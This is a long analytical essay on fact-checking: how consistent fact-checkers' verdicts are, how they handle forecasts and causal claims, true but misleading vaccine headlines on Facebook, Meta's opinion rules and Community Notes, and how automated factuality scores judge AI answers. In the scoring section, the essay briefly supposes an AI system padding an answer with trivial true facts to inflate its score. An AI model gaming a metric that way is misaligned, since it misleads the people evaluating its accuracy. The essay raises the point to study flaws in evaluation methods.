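The matching method probably makes agreement look higher than it is. The program compared the wording of the two organisations' summaries, and in a test on Lim's hand-matched claims it found 69% of the true matches. If two organisations understand a politician differently, they are likely to summarise the claim in different words, so the program is more likely to miss the pair. Their verdicts are also most likely to differ on those claims.

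Agreement also depends on the kind of claim. Snopes mostly checks rumours, and a question such as whether a photograph is genuine usually has a definite answer. A politician's argument in a debate is often harder to judge. Lelo (2023), in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, compared the verdicts of five Brazilian organisations on claims from the 2022 presidential debates that at least two of them had checked. He found widespread inconsistency, which he attributed to conflicting methods and different interpretations of the candidates' words.

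Some of the disagreement seems to follow the boundary between facts and forecasts. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta, Barker and Bowser of how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post's column handled three disputed subjects. The organisations agreed about whether climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, which is a question about causes and the future.

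### What agreement proves

The scholarly debate began with Uscinski and Butler's *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), which attacked the methods behind fact-checkers' verdicts. Uscinski and Butler objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact and rate predictions of events that have not yet happened. They argued that both practices come from assuming that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for honest political disagreement about them.

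Nieminen and Sankari found that PolitiFact had given one rating to several claims in 279 articles, a third of their sample. In one, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that millions of Americans needed mental health care, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that the numbers were similar across the country. PolitiFact rated this Mostly True. The claim about millions was true, but the comparison was doubtful, because Iowa had two beds per 100,000 people and the national figure was 11.7. A reader who saw only the rating could not tell which part was weak. Nieminen and Sankari knew of no research on whether readers misread such ratings.

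Splitting every statement into its parts can hide a misleading comparison, though. Suppose a politician compares politicians' average pay with teachers' average pay, and both figures are right but not comparable. Rating each figure True would miss the problem. Nieminen and Sankari suggest stating the comparison as a single claim and rating that, which means the checker is rating an inference.

Critics are right that truth labels do not suit predictions. In 2012, presidential candidate Mitt Romney said that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain. Experts told PolitiFact that this could happen, and it rated the claim Mostly True. But the experts' answer was about probability, whereas PolitiFact uses Mostly True for accurate statements that need clarification. Nieminen and Sankari still think the expert estimates were worth reporting, and suggest a separate category for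 claims that a checker can discuss but not rate.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from outlets that did not fact-check regularly, and had offered no numbers to support some of their criticisms. She also presented a study showing high consistency among fact-checkers. According to Poynter, her research on campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012 treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter this was because the two organisations' scales did not correspond, so One Pinocchio did not reliably mean Mostly True.

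That is a reasonable way to compare mismatched scales, but it makes agreement easier to reach. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives rates of 95% to 100% for claims in advertisements from the same two elections. Fact-checkers mostly check claims they already doubt, so most of their verdicts are negative. In Lee and colleagues' data, only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts were True or Mostly True. If two organisations each found 89% of claims inaccurate and handed out those verdicts at random, they would still agree this often:

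0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80

Against that baseline, 98% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.9, which is still very high. So Amazeen's conclusion that fact-checkers are consistent holds for claims like those in the advertisements, when the only question is whether a claim is accurate.

Her reply mostly does not address the original objections. Two organisations could both rate Romney's forecast Mostly True, and their agreement would not show that the forecast deserved a rating. They could also both give Klobuchar's three claims a single rating, and the two ratings would be equally confusing.

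Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, similarly argues that agreement between fact-checkers does not establish accuracy, because shared political bias could explain it as easily as shared access to the truth. He adds that Amazeen ignored the distinction between verifiable facts and claims about the future, which are unverifiable, or about causes, which are contestable.

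He is right that agreement alone cannot rule out bias, and fact-checkers are not entirely independent of one another. PolitiFact's article rating the DMX rumour False cited Snopes's finding from three days earlier. PolitiFact has also advised fact-checkers in Africa, Australia, Europe and South America, according to Nieminen and Sankari. Roberts and Koliska (2025), in *The toll of fighting misinformation*, observe that fact-checking organisations around the world increasingly share norms, practices and ideas about what counts as knowledge. This sharing may partly explain any growth in agreement between them.

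But the evidence does not support saying that bias explains the agreement "as easily". In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 news articles, so the researchers did not need to match claims. Another 1,128 Americans rated the articles from the headline and opening lines alone. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers from each side of politics matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. If a shared political slant were driving the fact-checkers' ratings, these groups should have matched them less closely.

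Markowitz and colleagues also researched ten of Trump's statements themselves, without using any published fact-checks. All four researchers agreed on eight of the statements, three of the four agreed on the other two, and their findings matched the published verdicts. They tried to test for party bias by repeating their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, but PolitiFact had only 11 suitable statements, too few to show much. Studies of whether verdicts match also would not detect a shared slant in which statements the organisations choose to check.

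Uscinski's suspicion is weakest when a public record can settle the claim. For example, congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, and a critic of any party can look that up. It is harder to dismiss for a claim about how the national debt will affect the economy, because there is no record to consult and experts' assumptions may reflect their politics.

Researchers have not settled the dispute since. Graves, in *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017), draws on his observations of fact-checkers to defend their "practical epistemology", or working method for deciding what is true. Nieminen and Sankari similarly accept some subjectivity as long as fact-checkers justify their judgements with evidence and publish their sources. Joux and Cardoso-Teixeira (2024) are more critical, arguing that fact-checks of election debates set up journalists' method as the norm, which encourages an "us against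 them" dynamic. In a later paper, Uscinski and his co-authors extend his original complaint to research on misinformation, which they fear could become "political conflict by another name" unless researchers define their terms better.

### Verifiable to what degree?

Uscinski treats claims about the future as unverifiable, and Nieminen and Sankari mostly agree. They rely on the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a claim is true if it matches how things are. A forecast has nothing to match yet, so they conclude that nobody can check it.

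Their argument shows why a checker should not call an open forecast True or False, but not that all forecasts are equally uncertain. Whether a reporter can check a claim depends more on the available evidence than on the claim's tense. If parliament has already passed a law raising the retirement age next January, a reporter can check "the retirement age will go up next year" in minutes, with only a small risk that parliament changes its mind. "The president lost his temper on the phone last night" is about the past, but if nobody recorded the call and the people on it disagree, a reporter may never be able to check it.

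Whether a vague claim can be checked also depends on how the evidence turns out. Nieminen and Sankari counted a PolitiFact article on a policy's "high unpopularity" as a check of an uncheckable claim, because someone has to decide how bad the poll numbers must be. But they accepted its article on Trump's claim that crime in Germany was "way up". Crime there was not rising, so nobody needed to decide how large a rise "way up" would be. If it had risen by 3%, the same claim would have been much harder to check. Trump's claim about the cause of California's fires was likewise easy to refute but would have been hard to confirm.

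Nieminen and Sankari judged that Trump's claim to have been tougher on Russia than Obama was uncheckable, because there is no agreed measure of toughness. A reviewer of their paper objected that fact-checkers often make reasoned evaluations without an agreed measure, and that no measure has everyone's agreement anyway. The researchers replied that their verdicts in such cases should be taken to mean that PolitiFact was in "a gray area".

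If verifiability is a matter of degree, agreement between fact-checkers becomes more useful as evidence, though still limited. When independent checkers reach different verdicts from the same material, the material probably doesn't settle the claim. Agreement may mean that the material settles the claim or that the checkers share a mistake. Researchers could give several checkers the same mix of statistics, causal claims and forecasts, then compare agreement for each type. The large comparisons by Markowitz and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues did not sort claims that way, so they cannot show whether fact-checkers agree less about forecasts than about statistics.

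A sliding scale would give fact-checkers more discretion, and Uscinski could reasonably object that discretion allows bias. A flat rule against checking claims about the future is easier to apply consistently, as Nieminen and Sankari's alpha of 0.83 suggests. But a checker who followed it strictly would have to skip the claim about the retirement age as well as Romney's claim about warheads.

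## What misleads people when every stated fact is true?

Statements that fact-checkers leave alone can still change people's minds. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that the vaccine-sceptical stories fact-checkers had not flagged on Facebook lowered Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine 46 times as much as the stories they had flagged. Many of the unflagged stories were accurate and came from mainstream news outlets.

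### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The researchers reasoned that a story can change behaviour widely only if many people see it and it persuades them. They measured persuasion with survey experiments and exposure with Facebook data.

In the first experiment, described by the vaccine news site VaccineNation, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 vaccine stories that fact-checkers had debunked. They reported how willing they were to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing it. A single false story lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a lot between stories.

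The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared vaccine stories. A separate group rated each headline on qualities such as surprise, plausibility and familiarity, and on how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. Only the harm rating consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered vaccination intentions more, but falsity made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for how harmful the headline made the vaccine seem.

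The experiments covered 130 headlines, and the Facebook data covered 13,206 links from the first three months of 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the researchers used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict how persuasive each link would be. They then weighted each prediction by the number of views, which amounts to this:

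effect on the average user = Σ (views of a story × effect per view) / number of users

Flagged stories got 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, and Facebook had about 233 million US users. At 1.5 points a view, that gives 8.7 × 1.5 / 233 ≈ 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' figure of 0.05. The researchers estimated 2.28 points for unflagged sceptical stories, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The unflagged stories were less persuasive per view, but far more people saw them.

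One of these stories, from the *Chicago Tribune*, got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. Its headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and added that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. All of that was true. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who scrolled past probably never opened it. Like the invented minister's remark about tax cuts and unemployment, the headline puts two facts side by side and leaves readers to infer that one caused the other.

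### How far to trust the estimate

The method assumes that a headline has the same effect in a Facebook feed as in a survey, and that ratings can predict the effect of the 99% of links nobody tested. It also assumes that the effects of successive stories add up. If every unflagged story had been as persuasive as a debunked one, the average user would have had to see about one and a half of them to lose 2.28 points. Unflagged stories were less persuasive, so the average user must have seen more than that. If the fifth sceptical headline moves people less than the first, the estimate for unflagged stories is too high. The estimate for flagged stories would hardly change, because few people saw even one.

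The researchers also estimated that up to 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical stories. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls this a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". A 2.3-point drop in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them would have got vaccinated.

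The data covered only links, not photos, videos or text posts, so the researchers treat their total as a lower bound. The 46-fold ratio might be smaller if those formats were included, because outright falsehoods may be more common in them.

Flagged stories got so few views partly because Facebook pushed them down in people's feeds, so the low figure is partly a sign that fact-checking worked. Unflagged stories had not necessarily been checked and found accurate. Some may have been false, although sites with low credibility ratings received only 5.1% of all views.

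*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), is cautious about effects like these. Its review found that misinformation strongly affects beliefs but has a small average effect on intentions, and that few studies directly measure behaviour. It still counts the *Tribune* headline as misinformation, because the headline implied a cause for which there was no evidence at the time.

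*Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper on how people talk about fake news, objects that many criticisms of vaccines are legitimate and that hiding them could deepen distrust of the media and institutions. Sceptical content may also mostly reinforce what its readers already believe. The experiments partly answer this last point, since random assignment shows that the headlines themselves changed people's vaccination intentions, at least for a few minutes. But the estimate does not show whether the headlines moved people towards a false belief. An accurate report of a real side effect would lower vaccination intentions too, and the method would count that the same way.

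### Corrections of mixed messages

Opinions can also make a fact-checker's correction less effective. In 2021, two researchers at Northwestern University reported three experiments on gun policy, using a newspaper interview in which an activist mixed factual claims with opinions. In the first, with 152 people, a fact-check corrected beliefs less well when the message it addressed contained opinions as well as factual claims. The same happened in the second, with 561 people, where corrections also worked better on people who could tell the two kinds of statement apart.

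The third experiment, with 389 people, suggested that those who failed to do so were capable of it. Their judgements followed their politics, so the failure looked more like motivated reasoning, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours. In the second experiment, the researchers aimed for samples large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so that experiment could easily have missed much smaller effects.

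Merpert and colleagues found that a short training session made people better at picking out checkable statements. The Northwestern researchers told half of the people who sorted the activist's statements how well they had done. This feedback made no difference to how accurate they found the message or how credible they found the speaker. If motivation is the main obstacle, teaching people the difference between fact and opinion may not make corrections much more effective.

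### Facebook's rule on opinion

In 2016, Facebook began working with independent fact-checkers who rated posts. Facebook labelled the ones they rated false and showed them to fewer people. Publishers therefore had a strong reason to argue that a disputed article was only opinion.

In August 2019 the *Washington Examiner* ran an op-ed headed "The great failure of the climate models". Patrick Michaels and Caleb Rossiter, who wrote it, belonged to the CO2 Coalition, a group that wants the world to burn more fossil fuels. Five scientists reviewed it for Science Feedback, one of Facebook's partners, which rated it false.

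Science Feedback's *Washington Examiner op-ed cherry-picks data and misleads readers about climate models* found both false statements and selective use of real data. The op-ed said that models had predicted seven times as much warming over the tropics as satellites and weather balloons had measured. A reviewer who had developed one of the satellite records put the ratio at 1.73 or 2.38, depending on the dataset. The models did predict too much warming there, but the op-ed exaggerated the error and left out the datasets and periods in which the models agree with observations.

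Popular Information's *Facebook creates fact-checking exemption for climate deniers* reports that the CO2 Coalition wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, calling the dispute "simple differences of opinion". Facebook removed the label in September 2019. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had decided the article was opinion and so ineligible for fact-checking, although its published rules at the time exempted only politicians' posts. In *How CO2 boosters’ op-ed slipped by Facebook fact-checkers*, Waldman (2020) reports that the group said a "conservative" employee had stepped in, which Facebook denied. Scientific American's *Climate Denial Spreads on Facebook as Scientists Face Restrictions* notes that the group could advertise on Facebook again once the label was gone.

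Andrew Dessler, one of the five reviewers, told Popular Information that he would not fact-check a call for a carbon tax, because it is a policy choice, but that whether climate models have done a good job is "either true or false". This seems right for the op-ed, because the question was how past predictions had turned out, and the temperature records bear on that directly.

The Japan Times (2021) reports that US senators led by Elizabeth Warren complained to Zuckerberg about the article. According to Poynter (2020), Facebook told fact-checkers in August 2020 that labelling something opinion "isn't meant to give a free pass" to false information. Some partners had understood the rule differently, including Summer Chen of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, who had thought she could not check politicians' opinions even if they contained false information. Facebook said politicians' statements were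 still exempt. Jency Jacob of the Indian site BOOM welcomed the change but advised colleagues to check opinion only "when data is being misused to make a false point".

Meta, Facebook's parent company, now excludes opinion from fact-checking in *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, but "content presented as opinion but based on underlying false information" may be eligible. The next table lists the four ratings that carry a penalty, from Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* and *How fact-checking works*.

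| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Content with no basis in fact | Adds a notice and greatly reduces distribution |
| Altered | Edited or synthetic media that could mislead people | Adds a notice and greatly reduces distribution |
| Partly False | Some inaccuracies, including opinion that rests on false information | Adds a notice and reduces distribution somewhat |
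| Missing Context | Content that implies a false claim without stating it | Adds a notice and stops recommending the post, but generally does not limit its distribution |

Fact-checkers already had Facebook's Missing Context rating, introduced in August 2020, when the *Tribune* headline spread. But the rating requires the implied claim to be false. One of Meta's examples is correlated data that implies "a causal effect that is verifiably false". Nobody had yet established why the doctor died, so a checker could have called the implied cause unsupported but not shown it to be false. Under a strict reading of the rule, checkers can rate an inference only if they could have rated its conclusion if it had been stated directly.

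The notice also carries a light penalty that leaves a story's distribution mostly unchanged. Nearly all of the estimated effect of unflagged stories came from the number of people who saw them, so the notice helps only if readers take in what it says.

### Community Notes

In April 2025 Meta confirmed that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States over the coming months, while continuing it in other countries. The replacement is Community Notes, a system that X, formerly Twitter, already used. Users write short notes on posts, and a note appears only if people who tend to disagree politically find it useful.

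Such notes can reach material that the old rules excluded. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed them after the November 2026 midterm elections. He reported that notes appeared on politicians' posts, which Meta's professional partners could not rate, and that some notes were not fact checks. A volunteer can add missing context without first showing that the post implies something false.

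But few notes get published. Meta announced in September 2026 that more than 1.4 million US contributors had produced over 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is 0.036 notes per contributor, and that X publishes only about a tenth of the notes its users write. The requirement for agreement probably hinders notes about interpretation the most, because people on opposite sides can agree that a number is wrong more easily than they can agree on what a correct number means.

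Community Notes also appear on few plainly false posts. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes appeared on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. A system that misses most posts known to be false seems unlikely to catch many that are accurate but misleading, though the totals Meta announced do not separate the two kinds of post. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is now testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and that its Oversight Board has urged it to keep professional fact-checking alongside them.

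Notes do seem to work when they appear. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, cite research in which notes cut the later spread of misleading posts by 61%. Their own trial tested whether AI could help people answer accurate but sceptical vaccine posts. Each of the 550 participants replied to one post that used statistics and one that told a personal story, some with an AI writing tool. On a scale of 1 to 7, people who wrote alone rated the effectiveness of their replies at 5.69 on average, and those whose drafts an AI had rewritten rated theirs at 6.16. The tools did not make people more willing to post their replies. Because participants rated their own work, the trial doesn't show whether the replies would change a reader's mind.

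### A wider remit for fact-checkers?

Fact-checkers can fairly say that their rules allow them to check misleading impressions. PolitiFact's test asks whether a statement seems misleading, and Meta's partners have had a Missing Context rating for years. Their case is weaker if they say they already deal with such material in practice. PolitiFact says the Meta programme focused on claims that the evidence shows are "clearly misleading or false". Allen and Rand say that platforms often give low priority to fact-checks on posts from mainstream sources, which have the largest audiences.

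Going beyond checking individual facts would mean judging selection and emphasis, where reasonable people differ. *Quantifying Public Engagement With Science and Malinformation on COVID-19 Vaccines* examined how one misleading piece about the vaccines spread and found that anti-vaccine sources were the most likely to share it. The paper classes the piece as "malinformation", meaning that it combines claims without adequate context in a way that creates a harmful picture. It acknowledges that the category's boundary is ambiguous and that the study could not determine how many of the piece's readers already opposed vaccines.

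Allen and Rand accept much of the objection. In Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, they write that work on misleading but not false content is far more open to charges of bias, and that people will almost never all agree on what counts as misinformation. They cite the effective shutdown of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, after conservatives accused it of censorship. They still want platforms and academics to widen their scope, and they suggest determining what is misleading through experiments that measure how content changes people's beliefs.

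An experiment could measure whether a headline misleads, instead of relying on one person's judgment. Researchers could show one group the *Tribune* headline and another a version that gave the number of people vaccinated and how many of them would ordinarily die within two weeks, then ask both groups how risky the vaccine is. They would still need good evidence of the actual risk to say which group was more mistaken. Such evidence exists for a vaccine but may not for the effect of a tax cut, so the method would be hardest to use on the causal claims that fact-checkers already find difficult.

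The evidence for having fact-checkers cover more is therefore uneven. Allen, Watts and Rand studied one subject, Covid vaccines, over three months. They make a good case that the posts fact-checkers flagged accounted for a small part of Facebook's effect in discouraging vaccination. They did not test whether rating more stories would have helped.

The older kind of fact-checking, done before publication, may be part of the remedy. Rand suggests that editors ask whether a headline is "likely to cause inaccurate perceptions" as well as whether it is false. Allen's example is the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election, about military ballots found in the trash, most of them votes for Trump. The story was true, but the headline did not mention that there were only nine ballots.

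## How do automated factuality scores treat reasoning and predictions in AI answers?

An AI system can also mislead people with true statements. Researchers who measure the accuracy of AI answers mostly check them one fact at a time, because a single answer can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. They then calculate a *factuality score*, which measures how many of the claims in a text are supported by a source or a set of search results. The software that does this has to decide which parts of an answer count as checkable claims, much as claim-detection programs do for journalists, and it often leaves out causal claims, forecasts and advice.

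### From answer to score

The standard method has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into *atomic claims*, short statements of a single fact.
2. The program drops claims that it judges unverifiable or irrelevant. Some methods skip this step.
3. The program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each remaining claim.
4. A language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
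5. The program works out the score:

score = supported claims / claims kept

Splitting an answer into claims gives partial credit to partly correct sentences. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Searching for evidence matters because models misjudge claims from memory. When ChatGPT checked another model's biographies without looking anything up, it put the share of supported claims at 82%, while human checkers using Wikipedia put it at 42.5%. With Wikipedia passages to read, ChatGPT's estimate was 48%.

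The second step sets the denominator, so it largely determines how the score treats reasoning.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore has no test for whether a claim is verifiable. Min and colleagues defined an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information. They avoided most opinions by asking models for biographies of 183 people, since biographies contain few debatable statements, and checked the results against Wikipedia.

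The *FActScore* formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *FActScore* warns that the formula does not suit debatable facts or writing that contains "intentional or implicit deception". *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions.

Some of the biographies still contained opinions. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, an assistant that searches the web, and classed five as subjective. One called the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements "heroic". The claim copied a journalist's tribute quoted on Wikipedia, but FActScore counted it as an error.

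The human checkers could also label a claim irrelevant, but the claim still counted in the score's denominator. The published figures add up only this way. Excluding irrelevant claims would raise Perplexity AI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that SAFE replaced a fixed source with a search engine to use current information on many topics. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, then uses a model to judge whether the claim is relevant to the question. It doesn't check whether the claim can be verified, so relevant opinions, advice and forecasts all count.

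In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". They also ran SAFE on five texts, where its relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and they judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. One of these was the construction date of a Sicilian castle, in an answer about what castles looked like inside.

VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims, defined as those describing a single event or state, with details such as time and place. Its prompt excludes opinions, advice, personal experiences and hypotheticals, but has no specific rule for causal claims or for plain forecasts such as "unemployment will fall". People comparing the lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

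Causal claims often get through VeriScore's filter and then fail for lack of evidence. One example is the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. Three annotators gave this claim three different verdicts.

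Annotators labelled 320 of VeriScore's claims using search results and found 55% supported and 3% contradicted. For another 40%, the evidence neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, often the connection between its parts. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a plausible causal link that no website mentions lowers the score as much as a false date. Song and colleagues searched further on 15 inconclusive claims. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and could not settle the other 11.

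### Claimify and its successors

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research. The paper defines a factual claim as one that people can objectively verify as true or false from evidence. Claimify removes the unverifiable parts of each sentence, resolves ambiguities, and then splits what remains into claims.

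One example sentence says that logging, mining, grazing and climate change threaten some organisms, which may not survive much longer without conservation. Claimify kept the causal claim about the threats and dropped the forecast as speculation. From a sentence about Islamic calligraphy, it kept the statement that styles varied across regions and dropped the interpretation that this variation reflected the creativity of Islamic civilisation.

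Broad causal claims are less clear-cut. The guidelines for human labellers classify "Leveraging AI is essential for maximizing productivity" as an opinion, although economists could study whether AI raises productivity. A causal claim seems more likely to be kept for checking if it is specific and doesn't sound like advocacy.

Claimify also drops a sentence entirely if its meaning remains unclear. In one example, a sentence cites CNN on the merits of solar power and adds that solar could dominate the US grid within 10 years. A reader can't tell whether CNN made the forecast or the AI system added it. If CNN made it, a checker could at least look it up.

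The next table summarises how the four methods treat material that is hard to verify.

| Method | Test for a verifiable claim | Opinions and advice | Causal links | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | None | Count | Count | Count |
| SAFE | None, but the claim must be relevant | Count if relevant | Count if relevant | Count if relevant |
| VeriScore | Describes one event or state | Dropped | No specific rule; often unsupported | Hypotheticals dropped; no rule for plain forecasts |
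| Claimify | Specific, and evidence could show it true or false | Dropped | Kept if specific; interpretations dropped | Dropped as speculation |

People can learn to apply Claimify's definition consistently with practice. Three labellers, one of them an author, applied it to sentences from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Their agreement rose from an alpha of 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the main study, after they had discussed their disagreements.

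Metropolitansky and Larson then compared the methods on the same answers. Precision here is the share of extracted information that is verifiable, and recall is the share of verifiable information that the method extracted.

| Method | Claims extracted | Sentences with a claim | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 24,185 | 99% | 82% | 87% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40% | 99% | 56% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58% | 97% | 88% |

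VeriScore's strict filter lost nearly half the verifiable information. Claimify did best overall, but its developers designed the test. The precision and recall figures also exclude sentences that Claimify flagged as too ambiguous to process.

Later researchers have not settled on one rule for which statements to check. The extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tells the model to extract any assertion that could be true or false, favouring recall over precision. *TriQua* (2026) keeps only objective, specific claims and turns a reported opinion into a fact about who holds it, so "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes a claim that critics expressed a positive view. *DEER* (2025), a test for AI-written research reports, sorts claims into three verifiable types and three unverifiable ones. The basic version of its verification step could assess at most 62.5% of the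 verifiable content.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a program meant to keep more of the reasoning. After splitting an answer into claims, the program restores causal, temporal and comparative relations that the split left out. It then checks and revises each claim to make it objectively verifiable. This last step may still change or remove a causal link.

### One answer, three scores

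Suppose the AI system that recommends closing a town's school makes 12 atomic claims. Eight are facts that a councillor could look up, such as enrolment and repair costs. Two are causal claims, that enrolment fell because families moved away and that the school's costs caused the town's deficit. One is a forecast that the pupils will do as well elsewhere, and one is the recommendation to close the school.

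All eight facts are right, but both causal claims are wrong. Enrolment fell because the town redrew the school's catchment area, and the deficit came from a drop in tax revenue. A second AI system gets both causes right and makes a sound case, but it gets one of its eight facts wrong, the year of the school's last inspection.

| Treatment of the other four claims | Badly reasoned answer, all facts right | Well-reasoned answer, one fact wrong |
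|---|---|---|
| Drop all four | 8/8 = 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Keep the causal links and find no evidence for them | 8/10 = 0.80 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Keep all four and find no evidence for them | 8/12 = 0.67 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

The badly reasoned answer scores higher in every row. The order would change only if the program found evidence about the causes. If it found support for both causal links in the well-reasoned answer and for neither in the other, the well-reasoned answer would score 9/10 and the other 8/10. But few websites are likely to explain why enrolment fell at one school.

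Keeping the four claims doesn't make the score a measure of reasoning either, because the score then penalises an answer for giving reasons at all. The badly reasoned answer's score would rise from 0.67 to 1.00 if the AI system deleted its causal links, forecast and recommendation.

Because every claim has equal weight, the wrong inspection date lowers the score as much as a wrong enrolment figure would, although only the enrolment figure matters to the decision. An AI system could also hide the error by adding 12 true but trivial facts about the town, which would raise the score from 7/8 to 19/20, or 0.95.

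SAFE and VeriScore reward longer answers directly, using a measure called F1@K:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of claims with support, and R is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. VeriScore sets K at the median number of claims that models make on similar questions, which was 21 for one set of requests for simple explanations. At that target, an answer with eight facts, all supported, would have a P of 1 and an R of 8/21, for a score of 0.55. An answer that argued carefully from a few relevant facts would therefore score badly.

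Min and colleagues' score misses omissions such as one in a model's biography of Mary I of England, which described her exclusion from the succession but never explained how she became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses omissions by collecting facts from documents about the question, weighting them by importance and measuring how many the answer covers. This could penalise an answer that left out the redrawn catchment area, if the documents mentioned it, but it would not show whether an answer that included the change drew the right conclusion from it.

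### How many conversations contain claims worth checking

The choice of extraction method also affects estimates of how often people need to check what AI systems tell them. In *WILDCLAIMS*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) sampled 3,000 English conversations, excluding mathematics and coding, from WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4.1 extract factual claims with a simple prompt and again with VeriScore's method, which together gave 121,905 claims.

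Human annotators judged 100 claims from each method, and two programs labelled all of them. One program used criteria from the ClaimBuster team's early work, and the other used Majer and Šnajder's prompts.

| | Simple prompt | VeriScore's method |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 31,108 | 90,797 |
| Conversations with at least one claim | 45% | 79% |
| Sampled claims that people judged check-worthy | 40% | 64% |
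| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, cautious estimate | 18% | 51% |
| Conversations with a check-worthy claim, by automatic labels | 32% to 41% | 64% to 76% |

The cautious estimate multiplies the second row by the third, which assumes at most one claim per conversation. It is probably too low, because VeriScore's method found about 30 claims per conversation on average. Changing the extraction method while keeping the same automatic labels raises the highest estimate from 41% to 76%. VeriScore's method extracted nearly three times as many claims as the simple prompt, although it looked strict compared with Claimify.

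Many of these claims appeared in conversations where the user hadn't asked for information. When a user asked for a fake lawsuit, ChatGPT cited a law that doesn't exist. In creative writing, 41% or 58% of its replies contained a check-worthy claim, depending on the extraction method. Only a third of user messages asked for information, and about 10% asked for reasoning. *WILDCLAIMS* does not estimate how many replies contained causal arguments or forecasts that the extraction methods left out.

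### True claims, false story

An answer can mislead readers by how it combines its claims, even if every claim is labeled correctly. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a test of this called MontageLie, named after montage, the film technique of rearranging scenes to create new meaning.

They started with 1,303 summaries of books and TV episodes. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, broke each summary into a list of events in chronological order. A program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new story with the events in that order. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, and she left him and later went out with John. The false version puts her going out with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

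The researchers made four false versions of each summary, from heavily shuffled to barely shuffled. They measured shuffling by counting the pairs of events in the wrong order and dividing by the number of possible pairs:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / all pairs

The easiest false versions had a shuffle degree of 0.80 to 0.90 and the hardest had 0.05 to 0.15. In a sample of 200 false versions, human annotators agreed that at least 96% at each level changed the meaning of the original, and that at least 98% kept the events intact.

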